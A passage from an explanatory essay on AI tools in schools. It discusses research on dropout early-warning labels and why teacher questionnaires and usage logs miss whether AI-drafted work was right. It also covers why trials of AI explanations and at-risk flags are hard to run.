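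Schools may have done too little with the labels, which would explain the uncertain result. About two-thirds of them logged in regularly, but nobody systematically recorded what they did next. Two randomised trials that Perdomo and colleagues describe also had disappointing results. In one, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states introduced an early-warning system in 2014. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but suspensions and low grades had not. The other, a two-year trial in 41 schools, had similar results.

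Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed a score for each pupil. Facts about the school and district, such as size, budget and average income, predicted dropout almost as well as all the data together. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Within a school, a pupil's test scores, race and gender were only weakly related to graduation.

If the school accounts for most of a pupil's predicted risk, a faithful explanation of her red label will consist largely of facts about her school. Her counsellor can't change these facts, and they apply equally to every other pupil on the list. An explanation that stressed her absences would be more useful to the counsellor but would misrepresent the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues argue that sending extra help directly to struggling schools would be just as effective, and easier to explain. They warn against assuming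 that the same holds in places with very different populations, such as New York City. A counsellor in a struggling school would also still have to choose which pupils to see first.

### What questionnaires and logs both miss

A questionnaire records what teachers think, including worries that never show up in their clicks. A log records what they did, including habits they have forgotten or would rather not admit. It may seem that the two together would give the full picture, but both can leave out whether the AI was right. Suppose two teachers each review 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain a mistake:

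| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 780 | 780 |
| Changed to correct a mistake | 90 | 10 |
| Changed for style | 130 | 210 |
| Mistakes that reach pupils | 10 | 90 |

A log that records only whether a draft was changed would be identical for both teachers. Asking them may not help either. Teacher B can sincerely report that she checks the AI's work and often changes it, because she has made 220 edits and remembers making them. To find the difference, someone who knows the right answers has to go through the drafts.

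None of these studies gave explanations to some teachers but not others and then followed both groups through a school year. Such a study would need a lot of data. If a tenth of the 1,349 Tutoria drafts were wrong, each group would have fewer than 70 wrong drafts, and about 170 are needed to detect even a fairly large improvement. Teachers without explanations could also see them on the screens of colleagues in the same school. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole schools to one version, but then they need many schools.

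Software also changes during a school year. Tutoria's developers switched from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 during the period that Borchers and colleagues studied, and Colleague AI's developers revised their product in response to the teachers testing it. In a long trial, a company would have to keep an explanation unchanged for months even if teachers complained about it.

At-risk flags are also hard to check. Researchers have to wait years to learn whether a middle-school pupil graduates, and even then the result may not show whether the flag was right. If the system correctly flags Ana and she graduates because her teacher helped her, the record will look the same as a false alarm. The system will therefore seem less accurate the more often teachers succeed in helping the pupils it correctly flags.
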